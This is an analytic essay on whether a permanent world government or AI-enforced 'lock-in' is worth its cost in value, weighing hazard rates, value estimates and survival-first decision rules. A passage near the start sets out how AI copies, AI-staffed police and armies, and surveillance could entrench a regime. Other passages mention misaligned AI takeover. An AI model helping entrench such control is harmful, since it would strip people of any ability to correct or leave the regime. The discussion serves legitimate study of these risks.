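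In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how a totalitarian state might last. According to Finnveden and colleagues, he considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, since a new leader may not want what the old one wanted. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Both claims could be true if most dictators lose power for reasons other than age, while the few regimes that outlast their founder change most when a new leader takes over. An immortal ruler would therefore avoid the succession problem but would still need loyal soldiers and police.

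*AGI and Lock-in* offers a way to deal with both problems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper concerns what such technology would make feasible, and its authors do not claim that anyone will use it this way. Their method has several parts:

1. The founders record their values in a mind, either an AI system they have trained in detail or a digital emulation of a human brain. A written constitution cannot answer questions about cases nobody foresaw, but a stored mind can.
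2. They keep copies in many places. Software that detects and corrects errors protects each copy from small faults, and distance protects the whole set from local disasters.
3. AI systems that share these values do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the regime no longer depends on human supporters who might desert it.
4. When a difficult case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind and tells it only what it needs to know. Other copies can check whether working systems have drifted from their original goals.
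5. The institution watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or settling space outside its control.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. They also assume that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals, a problem they considered unsolved in 2022. They thought a solution was likely with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without fear of competitors. If the problem isn't solved, they expect AI systems with other goals to take over, and the open world would not avoid that either.

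They think the steps about preserving information and defending against rivals are well supported, but they are less sure that nothing would ever change the machines' values. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

Copying an AI system protects a regime well against random drift but gives it no protection against mistakes in the original. Suppose the system makes the wrong decision in 1% of important cases. If nine copies decide independently and the majority wins, the error rate falls to about one in 82 million. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance that all nine err because of a shared false belief, adding more copies can't bring the error rate below one in 10,000.

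MacAskill compares consulting the fresh copies to the Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the Constitution means. He also imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Less drastically, rulers could design the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of people, to support the regime. They would not need to surveil such a population, because nobody in it would want to rebel.

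A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers secure power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Suppose the periods keep doubling and the regime has a 5% chance of losing power in each. It would then have a 49% chance of surviving 14 periods, which cover more than 100,000 years. If every period lasted only ten years, the regime would need to survive 10,000 in a row to last 100,000 years, and its chance would be practically zero.

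Entrenchment of this kind gives a low collapse rate whether or not the singleton governs well. Other reasons to expect a lasting world order depend on how well it treats people. Jebari and Adler answer doubts about stability partly by citing Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist who thinks people and groups will struggle until others recognise them as equals. On Wendt's view, only a world state that recognises all its citizens is stable in the long run. Francis Fukuyama expects liberal democracy to last because he thinks it satisfies human needs best. Neither theory predicts that an oppressive singleton would last, and Wendt's predicts that it would break down. A defender of the hazard-rate argument who accepts much worse values therefore has to rely on technology to keep the regime in power.

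### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Bostrom describes the main weakness of a singleton with the phrase "All the eggs are in one basket." If a singleton goes bad, there are no other states to limit the damage. In a world of many states, others may overtake a bad state economically, invade it, take in its emigrants or develop technologies that eventually reach it. Its people can also see that others live better and demand reform.

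The same outside influences also bring regimes down. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. Without such comparisons, a singleton is more secure but less likely to notice that something has gone wrong. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within its borders. These societies could provide examples of better policies but could not defy the central authority if it ignored them.

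A regime that wants to keep its values can make this worse. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very cautious institution could shield its AI systems from any reasoning that might change their values, even if this halted progress in philosophy. It could also stop technological progress. They are highly confident in stability for millions of years because stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a civilisation that stops at a dangerous level of technology keeps the hazard of that level. A civilisation that stops too early may also be unable to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. Stopping progress, the surest way to keep a regime in power, could therefore increase the risk of human extinction.

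Progress could itself cause fatal accidents. In a footnote, Finnveden and colleagues mention that an institution doing research in fundamental physics might accidentally trigger "vacuum collapse", a change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything. They think such accidents would be rare and easy to guard against, and doubt that they would add up to much risk. But for a singleton to have a good chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, its total hazard over that time must be so small that even rare accidents could make up a large part of it.

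In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that advanced AI would forecast events more accurately and further ahead, so leaders would be less likely to lose control through an error, and society could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. This could reduce the hazard from rulers' errors in the table instead of increasing it. Better forecasting would help most with dangers that people can test or have met before. It would help less with a technology that could destroy the world, because there would be no past disasters of that kind to learn from.

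Competence also isn't enough if the goal is wrong. The economist Robin Hanson has long worried that a world government might rot, commit civilisational suicide or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that these dangers seem distant under existing forms of government, because such a world government would probably be too incompetent to last. He is more concerned about futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals. Meanwhile, as culture changed, its population might shrink in comfort until nobody was left.

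In Hanson's example, the collapse rate is very low and humanity still dies out. He thinks the result could be quite different if a large regional futarchy had a long-term goal that ruled out the decline of civilisation, which might be what humanity needs to reach the stars. A reader of MacAskill's essay on Sisyphus risk doubted that falling birth rates are a lasting threat, because groups with more children tend to replace those with fewer. That replacement can happen only if groups can keep different customs for many generations, and a singleton that gave everyone the same upbringing might prevent it.

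The same reader doubted that a world government would be more peaceful inside its borders. Rulers may treat their people well partly because they fear foreign enemies, and without such enemies they might exploit their people more and face more unrest. The reader added that an AI system with no AI competitors might be more likely to turn against humans, because competing systems could find humans useful as allies.

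The danger of a revolt depends on who has the weapons. If the rebels have only rifles, the regime may fall without any risk of extinction. If two parts of the security forces turn on each other, both may have weapons that the singleton built to enforce its monopoly. An army of AI systems that share the regime's goals would remove most of this risk, since no general could order it to mutiny. But someone has to set those goals, and rivals would have reason to fight over who does. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post in favour of a world with many AI systems, warns that competition for control of a single organisation tends to reward the most ruthless people. It also calls such an organisation a single point of failure that would attract attacks and extortion. Both problems are most serious before the regime has secured itself.

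### The danger of founding a singleton

All of this assumes that a singleton already exists. Creating one carries its own risk, the transition risk k. Bostrom warns that the attempt could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group uses force while its opponents still have significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous in some situations.

War could begin before anyone attempts a takeover. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that several rival powers already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If they believe that one project is about to give its owner control of the world, they may attack first. The project's leaders might have no such plan, or might intend to govern well, but their rivals can't be sure of either. Being open about the project would make it easier to reassure them, but would also show them where to strike.

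An attempt might also fail without causing a catastrophe, and others might then try again. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance of leaving the world as it was. If people keep trying until one of the first two happens, the total chance of catastrophe is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14%

If the chance of success per attempt is only 5%, the total rises to 50%. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks oceans make it too hard for any state to control the whole world, so he would expect attempts at conquest to fail. Jebari and Adler reply that technologies such as nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyberwarfare have weakened this barrier. If Mearsheimer is right, the world would face the transition risk repeatedly without ever getting a singleton.

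A peaceful founding would avoid much of this danger, but a world authority that states joined voluntarily would probably begin with limited powers and let its members leave, so it would not yet be permanent. Removing the right to leave later could start the conflict that its founders had avoided.

The founding matters as much as anything that follows when comparing a singleton with the open world. The chance that an attempt to build a singleton leads to lasting safety was earlier called b. If we ignore the possibility of reaching safety after a singleton collapses, b is the chance that the founding avoids catastrophe and produces a singleton, times the chance that this singleton never loses power, times the chance that it never destroys humanity by mistake. If each of these is 90%, b is 73%. When life under the singleton is worth 5% less, expected value favours the attempt only if the open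 world has less than a 69% chance of becoming safe by itself. If each is 70%, b is 34% and the limit drops to 33%.

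## How much value a permanent order would lose

Estimating the relative value q requires judging two histories that nobody has seen, life under a fixed order and life in an open world that survived.

### What to compare

q is the singleton's value divided by the expected value of a surviving open world, which may be much less than the value of the best future humanity could achieve. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best future is worth 1, the singleton 0.08, and the surviving open world 0.10 on average. The singleton then misses 92% of the possible value, but q is 0.8 because the open world would miss 90%.

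*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines such numbers using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. Someone who puts q at 0.95 would therefore accept up to a 5% risk of extinction to get the open world instead of the singleton, and someone who puts it at 0.3 would accept up to 70%. Both futures must last equally long in this comparison, because the hazard rates already account for length. Few people would take the 70% gamble, but part of their reluctance may be a wish not to die themselves, which has little to do with the value of the long-term future.

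A world can score low against the best possible future without life in it being bad or barren. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that our own world, even without any of its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

The open worlds that survive may also be better than the average open world. In a hypothetical case, an open world is equally likely to become peaceful, with a value of 1 and a 90% chance of survival, or hostile, with a value of 0.2 and a 10% chance. The average value is 0.6 at the outset but 0.92 among survivors. A singleton worth 0.6 then has a q of 0.65, not 1.

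### If an earlier century had fixed its values

If the rulers of 1700 had made their values permanent, slavery might still be legal and hardly anyone would have a vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people since the rise of agriculture have lived amid a moral catastrophe, with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. They blame these wrongs on prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, so greater wealth alone might not have ended them. Even the victims often did not see that the arrangements were wrong.

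People in 1700 were presumably as confident in their values as people are now, so today's values probably contain serious mistakes too. Suppose an open world corrects one error each century, and leaving that error in place loses a fifth of the value then achievable. An order that fixed its values three centuries ago would now be worth 51% (0.8³) as much as the open world, and after ten centuries it would be worth 11% as much. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a regime that looks only slightly worse at its founding could have a low q over a long future.

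Moorhouse and MacAskill also list what people with different moral outlooks see as the catastrophe of the present. For opponents of abortion it is more than 70 million abortions a year, for cosmopolitans the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and for environmentalists the destruction of species and ecosystems. By nearly all of these outlooks, a permanent version of the present would be a great loss.

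The test is biased because it judges earlier values by today's. If values merely drifted without improving, each generation would still look back and see progress. A devout villager from 1700 who saw the present might wish that somebody had locked in the old values. Even by modern standards, the gain is uncertain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals, tens of billions of them every year, may offset most or all of the improvement in human lives, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

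The test also assumes that an open world keeps changing. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill recalls Max Planck's view that science advances because older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If people stop dying, or choose the values of their children and of the AI systems they create, that source of progress disappears. People might even alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. All of this could happen in an open world, leaving it with several fixed sets of values, and a singleton would then lose less by comparison.

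### Whether the future is all or nothing

In the test, value is a matter of degree. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a rival view, which MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. On this view, whatever anyone does now, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high value. A lasting order would then be either nearly worthless or about as good as any other good future.

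Even so, q could have an intermediate value in expectation. If the singleton has a 60% chance of ending up in the high cluster and a surviving open world has an 80% chance, q is 0.75. If near-worthless futures already count as catastrophes in the estimates of a and b, the two worlds' chances of lasting safety, including them in q would count the same loss twice.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that civilisations converge on good values. Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", that is, come ever closer to the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%.

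Growing wealth gives some support to this, because people tire of spending on themselves faster than they tire of spending on causes they believe in. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on the moral good. Extra personal spending is worth more until x reaches 1,000, and after that everything goes to the good. Someone with a million units of wealth would spend 99.9% of it on the good. If people become rich enough, most of the world's resources could go to the good even if people care about it only weakly.

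But the resources may go to the wrong cause. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people who build endless temples to their favourite god. Some selfish desires also never fade, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems for their own sake. An immortal dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Convergence would count against the kind of singleton that the hazard-rate argument supports, because that singleton's values are fixed and cannot converge on anything. The more reliably open civilisations improve, the better the surviving open world becomes and the lower q falls. Bostrom's suggestion strengthens the case only for a singleton whose values can change.

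Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, so most surviving civilisations end up close to it. This works only if the limit is low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that the present world is not already close to it. If it were, survival would add little.

The result also depends on how good and bad things are combined, and Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two methods. The first method measures the good and the bad on separate bounded scales, then adds the results. A single star system full of suffering could then keep a whole universe of happy people below half of the possible value, so a singleton that permanently mistreated a small minority could have a low q even if everyone else flourished. The second method subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the ceiling to the difference. In that case, if a million galaxies of happiness balanced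 a million galaxies of misery, adding one utopia around one star would make the future mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi use the word *valorium* for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is over a thousand times better than most of what people would otherwise make, a future without it is close to worthless by comparison.

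MacAskill and Assadi find evidence on both sides of whether the best possible experiences are far better than the best people have had. Bertrand Russell wrote in his autobiography that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that extremes of feeling may be less extreme than they seem. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life, and three days of the best possible experience with the rest of the time neutral. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years doubts that the best possible experience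 is more than about 1,200 times better than the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, partly because future minds may be capable of experiences that humans did not evolve to have.

They have two further objections, which apply to all three arguments. One is that different groups may divide the future's resources. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources, the future achieves roughly 30% of its potential, which is in neither cluster. (With thousands of groups, the average might be so predictable that most surviving futures came out about equally good, but the average need not be near the best.)

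How division affects q depends on whether value has a ceiling. Suppose ten groups have equal shares, and each has an independent 10% chance of having the right values. Without a ceiling, the open world achieves 10% of possible value on average, as does a singleton with the same 10% chance, so q is 1. Now suppose there is a ceiling, and one group with the right values is enough to achieve 90% of possible value. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten groups has the right values, so the open world is worth at least 0.59. The singleton is still worth 0.1, so q is at most 0.17. This assumes that the other groups do no harm.

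The other general objection is that someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth range of outcomes should expect a mixture of the two, which is not dichotomous. A defender could reply that the best futures are so much better if valorium exists that this possibility should dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning would favour still more extreme views. If a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better outweighs a more modest view, then a view with a factor of a hundred thousand should outweigh that one, and a view with a factor of ten billion should outweigh both. To avoid this, credence would have to fall as fast as the stakes rise, and nobody has good enough grounds for lowering theirs that quickly.

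These objections are strong against Dichotomy as MacAskill and Assadi define it, but they may not refute the weaker claim that most lock-ins moving humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value of a future without lock-in. This claim allows exceptions, such as an even division of space between a good civilisation and a worthless one. It would still seriously weaken the hazard-rate argument, because a singleton ten times as safe as the open world had a break-even value of about 0.10, and a typical lock-in of this kind would fall below that.

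### How easily a good future goes wrong

*No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to take the weaker claim seriously. It compares futures with a "best feasible" future, one as good as the best 0.01% of possible outcomes. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views, even mostly-great futures are a narrow target that humanity is unlikely to hit unless people deliberately aim for it.

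A society could be rich, peaceful and popular with its inhabitants and still have a flaw that removes most of its value. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and so let them outvote humans on every question. It might fill the world with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter too, or spend resources on rich and varied lives when only pleasure matters. Often no choice is acceptable under every reasonable moral view.

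In one illustrative model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the possible futures is worth about 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48.

In this model, a single bad rule can greatly reduce a singleton's value. If a singleton permanently fixes one factor at 0.1, and an open world would score 0.5 on it, q is 0.2 even if the two worlds are otherwise identical. If the singleton fixes the factor at 0.9 instead, q is 1.8. Rarity alone therefore does not favour the open world, which may also miss the target. The comparison depends on whether people who can still change course are more likely to find it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention ways this could happen,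 such as better moral reasoning, or trade and compromise between groups with different ideals, but they leave open how likely these are.

Scale may matter more than any of this. On views that count twice as much flourishing as twice as good, a happy civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A singleton that kept humanity on Earth to prevent rivals would have a q close to zero if the open world would otherwise settle those galaxies. But some environmentalists would prefer to leave the galaxies untouched, and people who give most weight to preventing suffering may see settlement as a disaster.

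Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the moral view matters with a choice between two options:

- The safe option has a 90% chance of a happy but small utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

The expected values below use their illustrative figures, with the dystopia as the worst feasible future. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

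| Moral view | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

A singleton that reliably delivered the small utopia would resemble the safe option. Someone unsure which of the three moral views is right has to put them on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that one method strongly favours the safe option, another strongly favours the ambitious one, and a third makes them almost equal.

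### What competition might destroy

A singleton could prevent one of the ways an open world can lose value. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an *evolutionary future*, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

The rise of agriculture is his main example. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial conflicts with hunter-gatherers, who had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change.

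Something similar could happen to digital minds that compete for work. Copies that worked harder or feared failure more would replace the rest, and traits with no economic use would disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, even consciousness could disappear if it did not help minds compete. In space, settlers who used every resource to reproduce and claim more territory might displace everyone who wanted anything else.

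Bostrom had already discussed such dangers in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued that unguided evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution. He wrote elsewhere that a singleton could control evolution by changing which traits help their owners to spread.

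Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its competitors. Distance gave some hunter-gatherers on remote islands an advantage of this last kind until ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

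P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

In a lasting open world, the first term is 1. If the other two terms are each 60%, a figure made up for illustration, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 36%. Assadi gives no estimate, and the bound applies only if humanity survives long enough for competition to take effect.

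He also leaves open how good or bad such a future would be. Competition helped produce the modern world, which contains much that is good, but he sees no reason to expect the fittest way of life to be the best one. He supports both points with the example of agriculture. Early farmers were worse off than hunter-gatherers, but a world council of hunter-gatherers that banned farming for ever would also have prevented modern medicine and mass literacy.

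Competitive pressure may seem weak now, since countries keep many customs and laws that put them at a disadvantage, and constitutions and religions last for centuries. Assadi warns that this could be temporary. Wealth per person is growing, and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the most competitive institutions. If growth stops while populations keep rising, people may again live close to subsistence, with little to spare for anything else.

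The effect on q can be large. Suppose a chosen open future is worth 1, an evolutionary one 0.1, and the singleton 0.6. If a surviving open world has a 36% chance of becoming evolutionary, its average value is 0.676 and q is 0.89. If the chance is 60%, the average is 0.46 and q is 1.3. When q is above 1, the singleton is worth more than a surviving open world is on average, and it is also safer, so the case for it doesn't depend on the hazard-rate argument.

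But a singleton prevents an evolutionary future only if it lasts. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. A lasting world government might become a tyranny, so he advises great care before anyone promotes one, and suggests that cooperation between states may be more promising.

### Futures worse than nothing

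Every future considered so far has had some positive value. If a century under the singleton is worse than no century at all, the calculation reverses, because longer survival adds to the harm.

A small chance that centuries under the singleton have negative value lowers q, the expected value of each century, without changing its sign. Let a century in the surviving open world be worth 1. If there is a 5% chance that each century under the singleton is worth −1 and a 95% chance that it is worth 0.5, then q is −0.05 + 0.475, or 0.425. If the chance of −1 rises to 40%, q is −0.4 + 0.3, or −0.1, and the singleton has negative expected value at any hazard rate. A lower hazard rate then makes it worse, since a singleton expected to last 99 centuries is worth −9.9 and one expected to last 999 is worth −99.9.

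With these values, q becomes negative when the chance of the bad outcome is above one in three. If the bad outcome is worth −10 per century, the threshold drops to about one in 21. At −10,000, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use for the worst feasible future on one of their moral views, the threshold is about one in 20,000. Nobody can rule out a chance that small for a regime meant to last forever.

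A single average also leaves out any link between how bad a regime is and how long it lasts. In the example with a 5% chance of −1, q was 0.425. But if the bad version lasts 10,000 centuries on average and the good version 1,000, the expected total is −500 + 475, or −25. A cruel regime might well last longer if it is more willing to watch everyone and forbid change. If humane regimes last longer because fewer people want to overthrow them, the total is higher than an estimate based on the average.

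If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about the scale of animal suffering, an order that permanently fixed today's treatment of animals could have negative value without anyone intending harm. There is some reason to think that futures full of misery are unlikely, because people who can end their own lives would seldom go on living if life were worse than nothing. But farmed animals have never had that choice, and a singleton could take it away from people.

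A singleton could be worse than extinction without containing any misery, if another civilisation would otherwise take humanity's place. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if that never happened, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. He suggests that if these civilisations would be as good as a human one on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. On a scale where the surviving open future is worth 1, extinction would then be worth 0.75. A singleton worth 0.95 would keep only four-fifths of the open future's advantage over extinction, so its q would be 0.8, and a singleton worth 0.7 would be worse than extinction. This matters only over hundreds of millions of years,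 because no new species would have time to replace humanity within 1,000 centuries.

The open world can also have negative value, for example if competition fills space with suffering workers. In that case q no longer measures quality, because its denominator is negative, so the comparison has to use the expected totals directly. If both worlds are worse than nothing, the one with less total suffering has the higher expected value, and it may be the one that ends sooner.

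## What survival-first rules say about accepting worse values

If life under a singleton is worse than not existing, an expected-value calculation counts each extra century of it as a loss. Under Premise 4 of the hazard-rate argument, humanity should instead choose the option with the highest cumulative chance of survival and consider value only when two options are equally safe. Several rules fit this description, and they differ over what has to survive.

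### What has to survive

The simplest rule is to maximise the chance that human beings survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons to refine it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, the species itself is not what matters, so it need not be terrible if humans evolved into something else or gave way to other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling.

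Max-PS deals with the second point by maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out the odd consequence that someone following Max-PS would not work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intended, because even an AI takeover that killed everyone would leave behind a civilisation that originated with humans.

Maxipok adds a condition about quality, since an outcome is "OK" only if it avoids existential catastrophe. A tie-breaker rule maximises the chance that humans survive and uses value to choose between equally safe options. The table shows which outcomes count as a success. Most of the examples come from Greaves or from MacAskill and Assadi.

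| Outcome | Human survival | Max-PS | Maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems replace humans and build a flourishing civilisation | Failure | Success | Success |
| A hostile AI keeps some humans alive and produces almost nothing of value | Success | Success | Failure |
| A few people survive a nuclear war and their descendants farm for subsistence ever after | Success | Doubtful | Failure |
| A permanent tyranny gives most people very bad lives | Success | Success | Failure |
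| A strong world government makes the future 5% worse | Success | Success | Success |

All these rules need a date by which to judge success. Over an infinite future, an open world with a 1% hazard and a singleton with a 0.1% hazard are tied, since neither can last forever. A tie-breaker based on the quality of each century would then favor the open world whenever q was below 1.

### The same lock-ins under each rule

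Suppose a surviving open future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Humanity can found a singleton that locks in a relative value of 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 or −0.5. Founding it raises the chance of survival either from 99% to 100%, as in the Strong World Government case, or from 1% to 99%. For Maxipok, the table assumes that a surviving future counts as a catastrophe if it is worth less than 10% of a surviving open future.

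| Relative value (q) | Chance of survival | Human survival, Max-PS, tie-breaker | Maxipok | Expected value (singleton against open world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% to 100% | Accept | Accept | Refuse (0.95 against 0.99) |
| 0.5 | 99% to 100% | Accept | Accept | Refuse (0.50 against 0.99) |
| 0.05 | 99% to 100% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse (0.05 against 0.99) |
| −0.5 | 99% to 100% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse (−0.50 against 0.99) |
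| 0.95 | 1% to 99% | Accept | Accept | Accept (0.94 against 0.01) |
| 0.5 | 1% to 99% | Accept | Accept | Accept (0.50 against 0.01) |
| 0.05 | 1% to 99% | Accept | Refuse | Accept (0.05 against 0.01) |
| −0.5 | 1% to 99% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse (−0.50 against 0.01) |

The three pure survival rules accept every lock-in. They accept a future worth −0.5, which is worse than extinction, to remove a 1% chance of extinction. They would do the same if the chance of survival rose by only one in a billion, or if the future were worth −1,000. Adding value as a tie-breaker doesn't change this, because the options are never exactly tied.

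The table also shows that premise 4 contributes little, because a pure survival rule changes the decision only in the rows where the singleton has the lower expected value.

A defender might treat small differences in the chance of survival as ties, so that value decides more cases. This can make the ranking circular. For example, an open world might have a 98% chance of survival and a value of 1, a mild singleton 98.6% and 0.8, and a strict singleton 99.2% and 0.6. If differences of less than one percentage point count as ties, the open world beats the mild singleton on value, and the mild singleton beats the strict one the same way. But the strict singleton beats the open world on survival, because they differ by 1.2 points, so every option loses to another.

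Another repair is to set a minimum, such as a 95% chance of survival, and pick the most valuable option that meets it. In the Strong World Government case, this gives the same answer as expected value because both options meet the minimum. But if the open world had a 94.9% chance of survival and a singleton worth 0.05 had a 95.1% chance, following the rule would mean choosing the singleton and giving up almost all the value for an extra 0.2 percentage points.

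Maxipok does better than the pure survival rules because it rules out the future that is worse than extinction. It still gives a different answer from expected value in three of the eight rows because it draws a line between an "OK" future and a catastrophe.

### When a loss of value counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature it could achieve. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

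Humanity could survive for a very long time in all of these except extinction. A singleton could belong to more than one class. If it banned new technology for good to keep itself secure, it would cause permanent stagnation, even if its people were safe and fairly content. If it developed every technology but used them for worthless ends, it would be a flawed realisation. So Maxipok may rule out some of the safest singletons.

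In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes cases where civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form. He distinguishes dystopias that almost nobody wants but people can't coordinate to leave, dystopias that a small group forces on everyone else (stable totalitarianism is the obvious example), and dystopias that people want because they are mistaken about what is good. A singleton of the last kind could be an existential catastrophe even if all its subjects approved of it. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's remark that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of the environment or of other animals, so their treatment could matter too.

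These definitions don't specify exactly how much value a future must lose. In its short account of the case against Maxipok, Forethought explains a "drastic" loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" of value might mean 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks some vagueness is right because the concept itself is vague. That vagueness may be acceptable in a discussion of which dangers are worst, but it causes trouble in a rule that treats all futures on the same side of the line alike.

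Suppose the line for an OK outcome is 10%, and consider a singleton worth 0.11 that raises the chance of survival from 99% to 99.1%. Maxipok favours it, although the expected value drops from 0.99 to about 0.11. Now consider a singleton worth 0.09 that is certain to survive, when the open world has only a 1% chance. Maxipok favours the open world because the singleton falls below the line, although the singleton's expected value is 0.09 and the open world's is 0.01. In both cases maxipok favours the option with the lower expected value, though the two singletons differ in value by only 0.02.

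Moving the line makes one mistake smaller and the other larger:

| Line | Worst loss accepted for a tiny gain in survival | Best singleton refused when the open world has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 99% of value | Just under 0.01, about equal to the open world |
| 10% | About 90% | Just under 0.10, ten times the open world |
| 50% | About 50% | Just under 0.50, fifty times the open world |

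In practice nobody would know q exactly, so the chance of an OK outcome would change gradually with the evidence instead of jumping at the line. If a singleton is certain to survive and has a 70% chance of being worth more than the line, its chance of an OK outcome is 70%. But the rule still doesn't account for how far a future is from the line. Suppose one singleton has a 70% chance of being worth 0.11 and otherwise is worth 0.09, while another has a 65% chance of being worth 1 and otherwise is worth 0.09. Maxipok ranks the first higher, even though its expected value is 0.10 and the second's is 0.68.

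Greaves proposes a definition that helps with the bad refusal. She measures the loss against the expected value of humanity's future at the time, instead of against the best future it might have. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Let P₀ be the open world's chance of survival and P₁ the singleton's. If extinction is worth 0, founding the singleton is then a catastrophe when

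P₁q < (1 − α)P₀

With α at 90% and an open world that has a 1% chance, the right-hand side is 0.001. The singleton worth 0.09 is far above that, so maxipok would now favour it. The singleton is even a large improvement on what people could expect, which Greaves, following Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls an "existential eucatastrophe".

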